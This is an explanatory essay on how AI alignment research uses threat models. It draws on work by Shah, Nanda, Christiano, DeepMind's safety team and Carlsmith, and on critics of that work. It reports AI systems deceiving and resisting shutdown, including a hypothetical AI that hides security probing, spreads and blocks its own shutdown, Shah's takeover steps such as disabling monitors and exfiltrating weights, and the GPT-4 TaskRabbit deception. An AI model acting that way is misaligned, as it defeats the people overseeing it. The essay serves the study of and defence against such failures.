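# Should AI alignment research start from a threat model?

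## What a threat model is, and what else can guide alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The worst result of failure would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Most of the systems that could cause one don't exist yet, so researchers have to choose problems using evidence from today's systems, which may differ from later ones in ways that matter, and arguments about future systems, which may be wrong.

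Some researchers begin with a threat model, which describes how AI could cause a catastrophe in enough detail to guide research. Others begin with a theory of change, which describes the steps by which a piece of research is supposed to improve the outcome. Still others begin with basic questions about how AI systems work, or with tools that should help in many scenarios.

### From attackers to catastrophes

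The term "threat model" comes from computer security, where it usually means a set of assumptions about an attacker. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a manual for people who write internet standards, defines it by the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has. In the usual internet threat model, nobody has broken into the computers at either end of a conversation, but the attacker controls nearly everything in between and can read, delete, alter or forge any message. In a more limited threat model, the attacker can only read messages, which is still enough to steal an unencrypted password. Designers use these assumptions to decide which threats to consider and which to rule out of scope. They need to rule some out because almost any system will fall to an attacker with enough determination and resources, so calling a system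 "secure" means little without specifying the attacker.

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning still use the term this way. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a threat model typically covers the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and a defence proposed without one is often either impossible or trivial to refute. Its inventor can dismiss any successful attack as not the kind intended, or a critic can break it by granting the attacker unlimited power. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, likewise says that attack success rates for different kinds of attacker cannot be compared.

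Alignment researchers use the phrase differently, because the danger they study may be the AI system itself, acting on what it learned in training, rather than an attacker. That system doesn't exist yet, so researchers can't inspect it. They need an account of where it would come from and how it would do harm, rather than a list of an intruder's abilities. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, divides a threat model into a development model, which covers how we get powerful AI, and a risk model, which covers how that AI leads to existential catastrophe. In his own development model, neural networks acquire general skills by being trained on diverse tasks. In his risk model, something about the world then changes, such as the start of a pandemic, and the AI adapts skilfully and continues to have a large effect, but no longer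 does what people want.

This usage has spread beyond DeepMind. LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears, has a wiki entry, *Threat Models (AI)*, that defines a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out and quotes Shah's two-part version as the ideal. In academic philosophy, Bales's *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) describes a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. In the one Bales explores, disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and concentrated wealth make one another worse until the total is catastrophic, which can happen without an AI takeover. He notes that anyone writing about the future must choose which claims to argue for and which to assume. He assumes, among other things, that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for humans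 to engage with. His conclusions depend on these assumptions. The term keeps part of its security meaning, since the writer still fixes some conditions and asks what could go wrong under them.

### Two ways to end up with the wrong behaviour

*Clarifying AI X-risk*, by members of DeepMind's safety team, gives working definitions for the technical part of a threat model. It sorts published threat models by technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe. It uses two technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, and gives a test for each.

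A failure counts as specification gaming if the system received bad feedback on its actual training data. The DeepMind team count feedback as good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would have chosen. Developers might want a system that wins a video game, but reward points instead because wins are rare and slow to register. *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (Nanda, 2021) gives this as a typical case of using a simple proxy for a complex task. If the system finds a spot where it can collect points forever without finishing, the training process rewards it for staying there. A well-motivated player would have tried to win, so the feedback was bad and the resulting behaviour is specification gaming.

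Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system meets a situation unlike those in its training data and its abilities carry over but its goal does not. A system that simply breaks down doesn't count, because it isn't competently pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. Neel Nanda, who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic when he published his overview, mentions a personal assistant AI that schedules in-person appointments during a pandemic. The assistant could have received only correct feedback before the pandemic and learned to get people into the same room, which was what its users wanted then. During the pandemic, it would still find free slots and book rooms as well as ever, but the result would be harmful.

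The causes can occur together, and the line between them is a little artificial. By the DeepMind test, a single wrongly rewarded example among millions makes a failure count as specification gaming, even if it almost certainly made no difference. The team acknowledge this as the main drawback of their definition. The test also depends only on outputs, not on the reasoning behind them. If a system with bad intentions gives a good answer to hide them, rewarding that answer still counts as good feedback, so if the system later misbehaves outside training, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

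Two more terms describe what a system with the wrong goal might do. Misaligned power-seeking means that an AI system gains power to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, since power is useful for almost any goal. Deceptive alignment means that a misaligned system behaves well in training to avoid correction.

### Nanda's five approaches

Nanda published his overview on 15 December 2021, after a year of trying to get into the field and finding it confusing. He sorted alignment research into five approaches, based on people's reasons for doing it.

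Researchers who are *addressing threat models* have a specific route to catastrophe in mind and do work that seems likely to block it. Nanda considers three such routes the most prominent. The first is the treacherous turn, which combines deceptive alignment with misaligned power-seeking. An AI with large-scale goals of its own pretends to be aligned until it is strong enough to take over. The second, which Nanda takes from Paul Christiano, is "you get what you measure". People train influential AI systems on measurable stand-ins for what they value, such as GDP for prosperity, and the economy comes to depend on those systems so heavily that nobody can correct the stand-ins. The third, from Andrew Critch, is a failure of coordination. Many actors acquire powerful AI at about the same time, existing norms and institutions stop working, and humans are harmed as a side effect. Nanda also cites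 a survey in which AI researchers rated five threat models, which only partly overlap with his three. Individual opinions were often polarised, but on average the researchers rated all five equally plausible. Anyone who builds a project on one of these models is therefore relying on an assumption that some well-informed colleagues would reject.

An *agenda to build safe AGI* (artificial general intelligence, Nanda's catch-all for the kind of powerful AI that matters here) starts from a plan for a system that works. In debate, for example, two evenly matched AI systems argue before a judge who may be less capable than either, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person uses many copies of a weak but trustworthy assistant to solve harder problems. Developers then train a system that needs less computation to imitate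 the whole arrangement, and repeat the process. Stuart Russell's assistance games leave the AI uncertain about what people want, so it has to learn this from their behavior. Nanda describes all of these as far from complete plans. Researchers with an agenda will often run the same experiments as researchers with a threat model, but they mainly want to know whether the procedure would yield a safe system, rather than whether a certain failure has become less likely.

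The remaining approaches depend less on any particular picture of the future. *Robustly good approaches* are those that seem useful in many scenarios. Nanda's leading example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. *De-confusion*, a part of what the field also calls foundational research, is conceptual work on ideas such as intelligence, alignment and values. It is for people who think the field understands these ideas too poorly to rely on any other current work to help. *Field-building* means increasing the number of capable people at work, which is especially valuable if the right problems will become clear only in the last few years before AGI arrives. It competes with the other approaches for people's time, but it doesn't help a technical researcher choose a problem.

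Nanda treats these categories as overlapping. In particular, he regards threat-model work and robustly good work as the ends of a spectrum. Most robustly good work also addresses some specific threat model, and much of the work aimed at a specific threat model would still be useful if that model turned out to be wrong. Interpretability, for example, fits more than one category. Nanda lists it under robustly good approaches but also recommends it for addressing the coordination failures Critch describes, and Shah includes it among the remedies for his own threat model. Two people could therefore do the same interpretability research for quite different reasons.

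### A piece of the danger or a map of it?

Earlier in 2021, Nanda had put some of these questions to Christiano in his *AMA* (2021), a question-and-answer thread on the AI Alignment Forum. Christiano had helped to make reinforcement learning from human feedback (training AI on people's judgements) a practical method at OpenAI, and he was then setting up his own Alignment Research Center. Nanda asked why people had written so little about concrete threat models for existential catastrophe, which compelling ones still lacked a good public write-up, and whether any neglected one would lead to very different research priorities.

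Christiano first had difficulty with the term "threat model", which he took to mean "a model of the space of threats" that people can each make for themselves, rather than an item on a short list that somebody might discover. Shah explained that he and Nanda used the term for one piece of the space of threats, once that space has been divided up. He compared this to security, where an analyst picks one set of attacker capabilities out of many and accepts that it may not cover everything. He then doubted the comparison, since security analysts may hope to choose a threat model that contains every threat they really expect.

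Christiano replied with his own security example. A *threat* would be a particular team of hackers with a particular motive. A *threat model* would be looser. The attackers might know one or two unpatched software flaws, they want to steal data or knock the service offline, and they may have a helper on the inside, though not one with administrator privileges. He added that there are vastly more possible threat models than threats. If a threat model picks out some set of threats, *n* threats allow 2ⁿ threat models, so ten threats allow 1,024.

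Shah's doubt about the analogy was reasonable, because security practice supports both readings. Rescorla and Korver expect a threat model to leave things out, but other security guidance treats it as a map. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft for the web standards body W3C, says a good threat model describes all the goals an adversary might have. The *Threat Modeling Project*, from the software-security organisation OWASP, says a threat model represents all the information that affects an application's security.

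If a threat model is meant to be a map, critics can fault it for leaving out a danger. Omissions are expected if it is only one piece, so critics have to argue instead that the piece is implausible or suggests no useful work. Alignment researchers now generally use the term in Shah's sense, as do Bales and the LessWrong wiki. A project can have both a map and pieces, though. In the DeepMind review, each published threat model is a piece, and the table that sorts them by cause and path is a rough map, with question marks where the team found no threat model to enter.

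### Why so few people write the stories down

Christiano offered several answers to Nanda's main question and labelled them as guesses. Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, he suggested, so people retreat to vaguer stories that are more likely to be true. Any detailed story written in a reasonable time will look obviously mistaken to a reader with the right background. That is demoralising, especially if other people then treat the mistake as a reason to dismiss the author's whole view. The work is also slow and hard. Many of the people most interested in the future of AI expect a very fast take-off, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities so quickly that there is not much story to tell. He also suggested that it is unclear what anyone is supposed to do with such a story.

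One reason a detailed threat model may be wrong is that each added detail is another chance for error. If a threat model has ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11 per cent. This matters less for a research guide than for a prediction, because a project may depend on only two or three of the details. DeepMind's team tried to include detail in their threat model where they thought it useful, and to stop before it became a distraction or a likely source of error.

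Christiano's last guess was that story-writing has a rather vague theory of change, and that most researchers have a more specific one that excites them more. This surprised Nanda, who had assumed that the threat model usually came first. He suggested that somebody who fears a world run by AI systems that humans cannot comprehend will choose different research from somebody who fears a single AI that maximises a subtly incorrect objective. He asked whether this was a bad description of how researchers think, or whether a vague intuition about what goes wrong was enough for them.

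Christiano didn't answer yes or no, but he thought most researchers have expectations about how far AI systems will have preferences, how explicitly they will represent them, how those preferences will relate to the training objectives, and how well humans will understand the systems. One can defend a view on any of these without writing a story. A story combines many such guesses, and his complaints were mainly about the combination. So a theory of change does seem to rest on beliefs about what could go wrong, as Nanda supposed, but those beliefs may amount to much less than a full threat model. For example, when someone in the thread asked for the most important thing the field had learned in ten years, Christiano tentatively chose the argument that training will probably produce a system that is "trying" to do something, and that such a system can perform well in training whatever that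 something is. This argument describes a mechanism, which is much less than a story about the end of the world. Christiano expected that if training does produce such a system, people who know the argument will notice the problem earlier than they would have by relying on experiments alone.

Christiano's own research plan is harder to classify. His theory of change for the Alignment Research Center was to find algorithms that work well in practice, that AI companies could adopt immediately, and that would leave everyone better placed for later alignment problems. He would then promote them by publishing, advising and consulting. He mentioned no particular catastrophe in this theory of change. Yet he plainly had threat models. LessWrong's list of threat-model stories includes one he had posted on 7 April 2021, three weeks before the thread opened. In the thread, he also sketched how he thought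 AI would most likely lead to extinction, with developers neglecting best practices, AI systems failing to predict a slow systemic collapse, and institutions fixing only the most obvious problems while everyone is "yelling about it". He did not say whether these threat models had shaped the research plan or whether he had simply thought about both.

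## How DeepMind's safety team turned a threat model into a research plan

Rohin Shah had recently finished a PhD and joined DeepMind when he argued publicly that researchers should choose alignment work by threat model. His talk, *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, was scheduled for 14 February 2021, according to the event notice, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*. In his abstract, Shah proposed that once researchers have a good story of how today's world leads to an AI catastrophe, they can judge a piece of research by how much less likely it makes that story.

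### Why both halves matter

Shah argued in the talk that researchers need a risk model to find solutions and a development model for those solutions to apply to real systems. He said both models should use the same notion of AGI, since otherwise researchers may have reasons to expect one kind of system and a remedy for another. He also said the field didn't yet have compelling examples of either model.

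One of Shah's examples was the utility maximizer, an AI that gives every outcome a score and acts to get the highest score it can. In its risk model, the system will seek power, survival and resources because they help with almost any plan. Developers could respond by building a system that settles for a good result instead of the best possible one, penalising it for having large effects on the world, or having it learn the right scores from human behaviour. But the example doesn't explain how anyone would come to build a utility maximizer, and Shah's slide indicated that he didn't know how likely one was.

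Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, has the reverse problem, as do language models, which learn by predicting missing words. Shah found it plausible that either could lead to AGI, but neither description includes a way for the AGI to cause a catastrophe, so this time he suggested no solutions.

Shah's own threat model, which he named "bad generalization", has both halves. In it, a skilled AI goes wrong when the world changes. He called its development model debatable but more likely than not, and he drew five kinds of solution from the whole threat model. Developers can train on the right objective, use interpretability to check that the network has learned the right concepts, use adversarial training to search for situations in which it generalises badly, or choose data and network designs that favour the generalisation they want.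 They can also have the system detect unfamiliar conditions and fall back on a safe policy. Nanda's scheduling assistant, for example, might detect the pandemic and stop booking rooms until somebody confirmed that people still wanted to meet.

This list shows how researchers can derive projects from a threat model. Ranking the projects is harder, because Shah's test requires researchers to estimate how much each kind of work lowers the chance of the catastrophe. His slides contain no such estimates.

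### Sorting ten threat models

In November 2022, Shah's team summarised ten threat models in *Threat Model Literature Review*, including a new one by Shah, and listed the strengths and weaknesses of each. The team assessed how useful each model was for generating and prioritising alignment projects, and warned readers not to treat the lists as overall verdicts.

DeepMind's companion categorization sorts the ten threat models by technical cause and path to catastrophe. Eight end in misaligned power-seeking. Of these, five involve both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, two rely mainly on goal misgeneralization, and one relies on specification gaming. In the other two, specification gaming leads to catastrophe through many interacting systems that people depend on and can't easily stop. None of the ten describes goal misgeneralization, with or without specification gaming, leading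 to catastrophe through interacting systems. The team wanted someone to fill this gap, though they admitted that they hadn't analysed the multiple-system case much.

The team took the cluster of five threat models as a sign that alignment researchers agree more about the sources of risk than their disputes suggest. The researchers still disagree about how hard the problem is and what would count as solving it. The evidence of agreement is somewhat weaker because the team had looked mainly at popular writing about technical failures, and one of the five threat models was Shah's.

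### Program search and the sharp left turn

Shah's new threat model, program search, replaces the details of AI training with a much cruder procedure. It starts with a neural network whose parameters, θ, are random. It then adds a small random change, δ, keeps the change if θ + δ does better than θ on the training task, and repeats this step a very large number of times. Nobody would build AGI this way, but Shah claims that whatever method does produce AGI will have similar safety properties, as long as the search is large, the feedback is frequent and informative, the network can express many different programs, and the task is hard enough to demand powerful abilities. Scaled-up language models could meet these conditions, as could many AI agents learning together in a complex environment.

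In the risk model, the search finds a program that approximates consequentialist reasoning, because such reasoning helps with many tasks. In its pure form, the program considers every possible plan *p*, uses a world model *W* to predict its outcome, scores that outcome with a metric *M*, and carries out the plan for which *M*(*W*(*p*)) is highest. No real system could consider every plan, so a key uncertainty in the model is what a feasible approximation would look like and whether it would be dangerous in the same way.

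The danger comes when *M* differs greatly from what humans value and can rise much further with more resources. Suppose *M* is the number of paperclips. A plan to print gibberish forever scores about zero. A plan to order paperclips with the designers' money scores about a million before the designers notice and switch the system off. Under a third plan, the system behaves well while secretly looking for security flaws, then spreads to other data centres, makes shutdown impossible and makes as many paperclips as it can. This plan scores vastly higher, so the program chooses it.

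The reviewers liked how much Shah had left out, since a threat model that covers many ways of building AGI will probably still apply if the most likely one changes. But because the threat model includes so little about training, they found it hard to judge how likely the danger is with current technology. They also wanted more argument that the search would find a consequentialist at all. The third plan is far more complicated than the other two, so a real system may be less likely to find it, although many dangerous plans have short descriptions.

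Nate Soares's sharp left turn is a much more specific forecast. At some point, an AI system's abilities start to generalise so well that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering and can threaten the whole world more or less alone. The techniques that had kept it aligned stop working at the same moment, for essentially the same reason. Soares argues that being effective has a coherent structure that training can find, but that this structure doesn't constrain the system's goals. The alignment techniques seemed to have set those goals but had only shaped the behaviour of a weaker system, and a stronger one can work around them.

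This threat model is useful for generating research because it requires any proposed technique to keep working at a high level of capability, ideally while something is trying to defeat it. But the reviewers found little direct argument that the turn will happen. Soares relies heavily on an analogy with humans, who came to understand what evolution had "optimized" them for and did not adopt it as their goal. The reviewers replied that evolution was not trying to instil goals that would last. They also saw little evidence of sudden turns in machine learning, where abilities tend to emerge gradually, though Soares's model doesn't predict that such evidence would be visible yet. Krakovna thought that if the turn was likely enough, the team should aim more of its research at surviving it.

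The reviewers were inconsistent about how much of a development model they wanted. They said Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI was hard to turn into concrete research questions because it lacked one. Yet they wondered whether Ajeya Cotra's detailed account of training was unnecessary, because any method that produced a competent, creative planner would pose a similar threat. The right amount of detail seems to depend on the project. Researchers need to know how developers will train AGI if they are designing a training method, but may not if they are designing security around a finished system.

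### The consensus threat model

The team then asked which threat model would most likely describe an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, if one occurred. This leaves open how likely such a catastrophe is. The threat model they settled on was closest to Cotra's.

In its development model, DeepMind's safety team assumes that companies scale up foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data, and fine-tune them with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The team also assumes that AGI doesn't need many more fundamental innovations.

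In the team's risk model, specification gaming and, to a slightly greater degree, goal misgeneralization produce a misaligned consequentialist, a system that chooses between plans using a metric its designers didn't intend. The system then seeks power. This may happen mainly during fine-tuning, because the tasks involved reward planning more than the original training does. A scratchpad for memory and planning might speed the process up. Developers don't catch the problem because seeking power leads the system to become deceptively aligned. Interpretability is hard, so they can't easily look inside it. Important people don't understand the problem, and society responds inadequately to warning shots that reveal planning, strategic awareness or deception. It may also be unclear who actually controls AI development.

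So a catastrophe requires a series of failures, some by people and some by machines. Research might avert it by preventing any one of them.

### From the risk model to projects

In March 2023 Krakovna and Shah set out the team's plan. They pictured training as a path through a space of possible AI systems, which by default ends among highly competent, misaligned ones. The team hoped to find a turning point along the way, such as a moment when training rewarded deception, and steer towards an aligned system instead. Their techniques therefore wouldn't have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence, as long as they worked before training produced one.

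The team divided the work into components, which help build an aligned system, and enablers, which make it easier to get the components right. The components correspond to the two technical causes. To improve feedback, the team worked on scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge outputs they couldn't judge alone, and on process-based feedback, which rewards the steps a system takes and not only the result. To deal with goal misgeneralization, they studied the problem directly and used red-teaming, a search for inputs that make a system misbehave. One early reader fairly objected that "mitigating goal misgeneralization" sounded more like a problem statement than a piece of research.

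The enablers address later steps in the threat model. Because a deceptive system hides its goals, the team used mechanistic interpretability and cross-examination to look for misaligned reasoning. They developed capability evaluations, which test whether a system has dangerous abilities, and tried to predict sudden changes during training. They also wanted ways to detect whether a system was pursuing goals at all. Finally, they reached out to people inside the company and at other institutions who might otherwise ignore a warning.

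Krakovna and Shah were less confident than OpenAI that the components would work by default, so they relied more on the enablers. This fits the threat model, because if an AI system can behave well to avoid correction, its good behaviour in training is weak evidence that the training worked.

The team's disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, explain some of the other choices. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects eight members' responses to his list of reasons to expect disaster. They mostly agreed that a system trained on even a perfect objective may not adopt it as a goal, so better feedback alone would not be enough. But they rejected his view that somebody must use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building an unaligned one. They preferred to work on cooperation, partly through demonstrations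 of misalignment. The enablers can help with this too, since a tool that detects deception can also produce evidence to persuade decision-makers. Several members also thought that researchers could construct early examples of problems that would otherwise appear only in dangerous systems. If such examples don't help, as Yudkowsky argues, much of the plan would serve little purpose.

Process-based feedback is an example of research that went from a threat model to an experiment. Suppose an AI has to write tests for a computer program and then write the program. It could write easy tests followed by a bad program that passes them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing reinforces both steps, so the AI learns to write easy tests. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shah described a DeepMind method that removes this incentive. An overseer grades the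 tests by how useful they seem likely to be, and nothing that happens later changes the grade. This works even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick. The drawback is that the overseer will also mark down brilliant ideas that it doesn't understand. Shah said that the idea was very old and that his team's main contribution was to show it working with existing language models.

### Second thoughts and a broader plan

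Krakovna later reviewed the DeepMind consensus model and still endorsed it, with one significant doubt. Deceptive alignment requires a system to be strongly directed towards a goal, so she was uncertain how likely it was to arise in large language models, compared with other ways for AI to become dangerous. She also wanted to add a newer threat model from Soares, "deep deceptiveness", in which it is hard to remove a system's capacity for deception without damaging its general abilities. If deceptive alignment is unlikely, the plan's tools for uncovering hidden goals are less valuable, but better feedback is still useful.

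Threat models remained part of how DeepMind explained its work. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), who had by then worked on AI safety and alignment at DeepMind for almost a year, recalled often discussing with executives and other companies what the threat models were. DeepMind's next major plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), used threat models differently. It began with five assumptions about AI development and drew consequences from each.

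| Assumption | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI will keep coming from the current approach: more computation and data, learning and search, and better algorithms | Prepare safety measures that fit into today's training methods |
| AI abilities will not stop at the human level | Use AI to help people supervise AI |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Have measures that developers can introduce at short notice |
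| AI that automates research could make progress accelerate | Be ready to hand more safety work to AI |
| Abilities will not make large jumps while computation and research effort grow gradually | Test the plan as systems improve, and leave the most distant abilities for later |

This model of AI development is much fuller than the 2022 version, and the team explained what would undermine it. If the current approach to AI stalled, much of the team's research would become less relevant, but so would the danger. If a different approach replaced it, the team would have to fundamentally rethink the plan.

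The risk model became looser. Shah and colleagues describe four risk areas. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example by attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend. Mistakes are harms the AI doesn't foresee, as when a system running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing just one of them wouldn't have prevented the harm. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment, leaving mistakes to ordinary safety engineering and structural risks largely to new norms and institutions. Most of the danger in Critch's threat model therefore falls outside the plan.

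The team grouped these risks by the measures that would address them and said it was not focusing on concrete pathways to harm. Loss of control, for instance, falls under several categories instead of having its own. Deliberately setting an AI loose counts as misuse, because the remedies resemble those for other misuse. An AI escaping control against its developer's wishes counts as misalignment, and society gradually surrendering control is a structural risk.

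For misalignment, the plan has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train an aligned system, using AI-assisted oversight and a wide range of difficult training cases. They also prepare for this to fail by treating the AI as an untrusted insider, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. The second defence depends less on the 2022 risk model because it can limit the damage whether the AI's wrong goal came from bad feedback or bad generalization.

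The team put off addressing dangers that depend on AI abilities they couldn't yet foresee, including dangers specific to superintelligence. This decision relies heavily on the assumption that progress will be gradual, which should give them time to see such dangers coming. They acknowledged that the plan would be stronger if it covered future developments exhaustively.

### What the threat model still decides

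DeepMind's work is still driven by threat models, but less directly than Shah proposed in 2021. Much of the plan is now based on assumptions about AI development, and many of its safety measures don't depend on a single account of how a catastrophe would happen. On Nanda's spectrum, the plan has moved towards robustly good work. But the team still uses specific threat models to make some decisions, as is clear from Rob Wiblin's interview with Shah, recorded on 4 December 2025, when Shah was DeepMind's head of AGI safety and alignment.

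Shah told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI could more easily cause trouble inside the company, where it might have extensive permissions, than outside, where it had no access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), so tests before a public release do little about this danger. He reasoned that an AI attempting a takeover might start a copy of itself with the monitors turned off, or smuggle its weights past Google's security and run elsewhere. His countermeasures follow from those steps. AI agents should have identities separate from the employees they work for, start with few permissions, and justify each request for another in writing. A monitor should read their reasoning and send the most suspicious cases to humans. Shah expected such arguments to be DeepMind's main case that its Gemini models were safe from misalignment in the medium term.

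Shah did not think catastrophic misalignment was likely. He considered it plausible enough to justify a great deal of work, but had seen no argument that made it the default outcome. He thought training might well teach AI systems to deceive, but he expected reinforcement learning to use tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, which would naturally teach systems to seek reward within that time. Taking over the world makes sense only for a system with much longer-term goals. Short-term deception could develop into such goals, and Shah knew of no argument that ruled this out. He also took little comfort from the good behaviour of current systems, because they weren't yet capable enough to pose the problems that worried him.

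Shah chose research by looking at what was already going wrong, forecasting what would go wrong with the next few models, over "a year perhaps", and addressing it with fairly normal machine learning research. Some of the team's plans extended up to five years ahead. He thought it would be hubris to claim to have found every problem that superintelligence might bring, and he wanted the option of slowing down or pausing if the team was unprepared for the next one. Recent experience supported his caution about long-range plans. Two or three years earlier, many people had wanted to add alignment research to training data so that AI could help with it. By 2025 the prevailing view leaned towards keeping it out, because it might teach a system to act like a malicious AI or to evade safety measures.

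By then, Shah thought the main bottleneck was implementation. A new version of Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, from following instructions to running quickly, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at meeting any of the others. His team had plenty of ideas and increasingly needed software engineers to implement the obvious ones. If outside researchers wanted companies to use their work, he advised them to offer a solution or a way to measure a problem, try the simplest method first, and check how much computation and delay it would add.

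## The charge that threat models are too narrow or out of date

Some critics doubt that detailed threat models are a good guide to research. They object that such stories are too specific to be true, that many of them predate modern language models, or that a story about one misbehaving system draws attention away from other dangers. Answering one of these objections usually does little to answer the others.

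### The price of detail

Christiano thought that concrete stories were almost certainly wrong. Carlsmith (2021) showed in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* how quickly a story's probability falls as it gains detail. He divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones, so that he could multiply the probabilities.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
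|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than attractive AI that sometimes does | 40% | 21% |
| Some AI in use seeks power this way and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
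| This grows until roughly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. Small changes to the individual probabilities can produce a revision of that size. For instance, raising the two 40 per cent figures to 60 would bring the total to almost 12 per cent. Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable" and warned that long chains of probabilities are prone to bias, partly because it is hard to imagine how likely the fifth premise would seem to someone who had seen the first four come true.

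A threat model that stopped at the fourth premise would be more than two and a half times as likely as the full one, but it would leave out the step from a very expensive accident to a permanent loss of control, along with any research on how to recover from the accident. The full threat model can still be a useful guide despite its low total probability. Carlsmith's figure covers only one kind of AI catastrophe, and a project that halved the third probability would halve the total even if some of the other numbers were badly wrong.

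DeepMind's consensus threat model drew a similar objection. A critic pointed out that training on human feedback already rewards answers that fool the people giving the feedback. The critic argued that this ordinary deception could lead to catastrophe without an AI that plans to gain power, and that this simpler story should be more probable. One member of the DeepMind team, speaking personally, replied that the simplest story is "doom happens", which gives researchers nothing to work on. The team member argued that a detail is worth adding if it keeps most of the probability and suggests a way to attack the problem, and thought that explicit deception did both. They guessed the odds at 20 to 1 that a misalignment catastrophe would involve it, and if the AI in some sense knows that its designers would object, researchers can try to extract that knowledge.

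The critic still had a good point about the research. People often deceive others by first deceiving themselves, and training might give an AI habits that mislead people without any explicit plan to do so. A threat model that assumes such a plan makes it possible to build tools that search for thoughts about deception, but those tools could miss these habits.

When DeepMind's reviewers assessed program search, they acknowledged that detail has drawbacks and benefits. Their difficulty with Carlsmith's report shows that counting premises is a crude way to measure useful detail, because his six premises contain little about how developers would train the system.

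### Stories older than language models

In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that events have made the classic threat models out of date. They examine two premises. The first, orthogonality, is that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. This alone is only a reason for caution, so the classic argument needs a stronger version, in which an AI's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. The second, instrumental convergence, is that power and self-preservation help with almost any goal. In one of Nick Bostrom's examples, an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain of its count, so it turns the solar system into equipment for checking.

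Language models don't look like this. They learn by imitating human text, so Salib and Goldstein expect their goals to resemble human ones. They also say that the models have become excellent reasoners without showing any tendency to maximise something. The essay cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought its proponents vastly overstated the case that catastrophe is the default outcome.

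This is a strong argument against treating an AI's goals as a random draw, but a weaker one against DeepMind's consensus model, in which bad goals come from faults in training. Salib and Goldstein also identified the weak point in their own case. Developers train reasoning models in a second stage that rewards chains of reasoning that reach correct answers. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, which mastered board games with strategies people often find alien. If imitation made language models human-like, they wrote, this second stage might make them less so.

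Salib and Goldstein also did not conclude that human-like AI would be safe. Humans fight over scarce resources, and AI systems might compete with humans for them too. Each side's behaviour would depend on what it expected from the other. As a first step, they proposed giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to hold property, make contracts and bring certain lawsuits. They had therefore replaced one threat model with another, and moved from technical remedies to legal ones.

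Experiments on current systems offer evidence beyond these two arguments. Researchers have reported that language models lie, blackmail and resist shutdown in tests. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, found much of this evidence weak. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but her trainers never worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimp, Nim, he discovered that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs.

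Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They object to its reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretations. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. In other tests, researchers tell a model both to finish its work at all costs and to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model then wavered between the two. They think scheming is possible, and they want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

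Others doubt that even careful experiments of this kind reveal much about future AI. They argue that a model that reasons well will reason through whatever scenario it receives. If it writes about preserving itself, that may be no better evidence that AI is dangerous than a passage about universal oneness would be that AI is spiritual. In their view, researchers are projecting threat models for superintelligence onto systems that lack what those threat models require, such as goals that survive a small change of wording. The research may then amount to product testing that companies would have paid for anyway.

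Steven Byrnes uses the same gap to defend his own threat model. He studies "brain-like" AGI, a reinforcement learning agent that builds a model of its surroundings and has separate parts for choosing actions and judging results. He argues that sharing the name "AI" doesn't make this agent and a language model alike, any more than being animals makes a frogfish and a human alike. If he is right, the behaviour of language models, whether good or bad, is weak evidence about his threat model.

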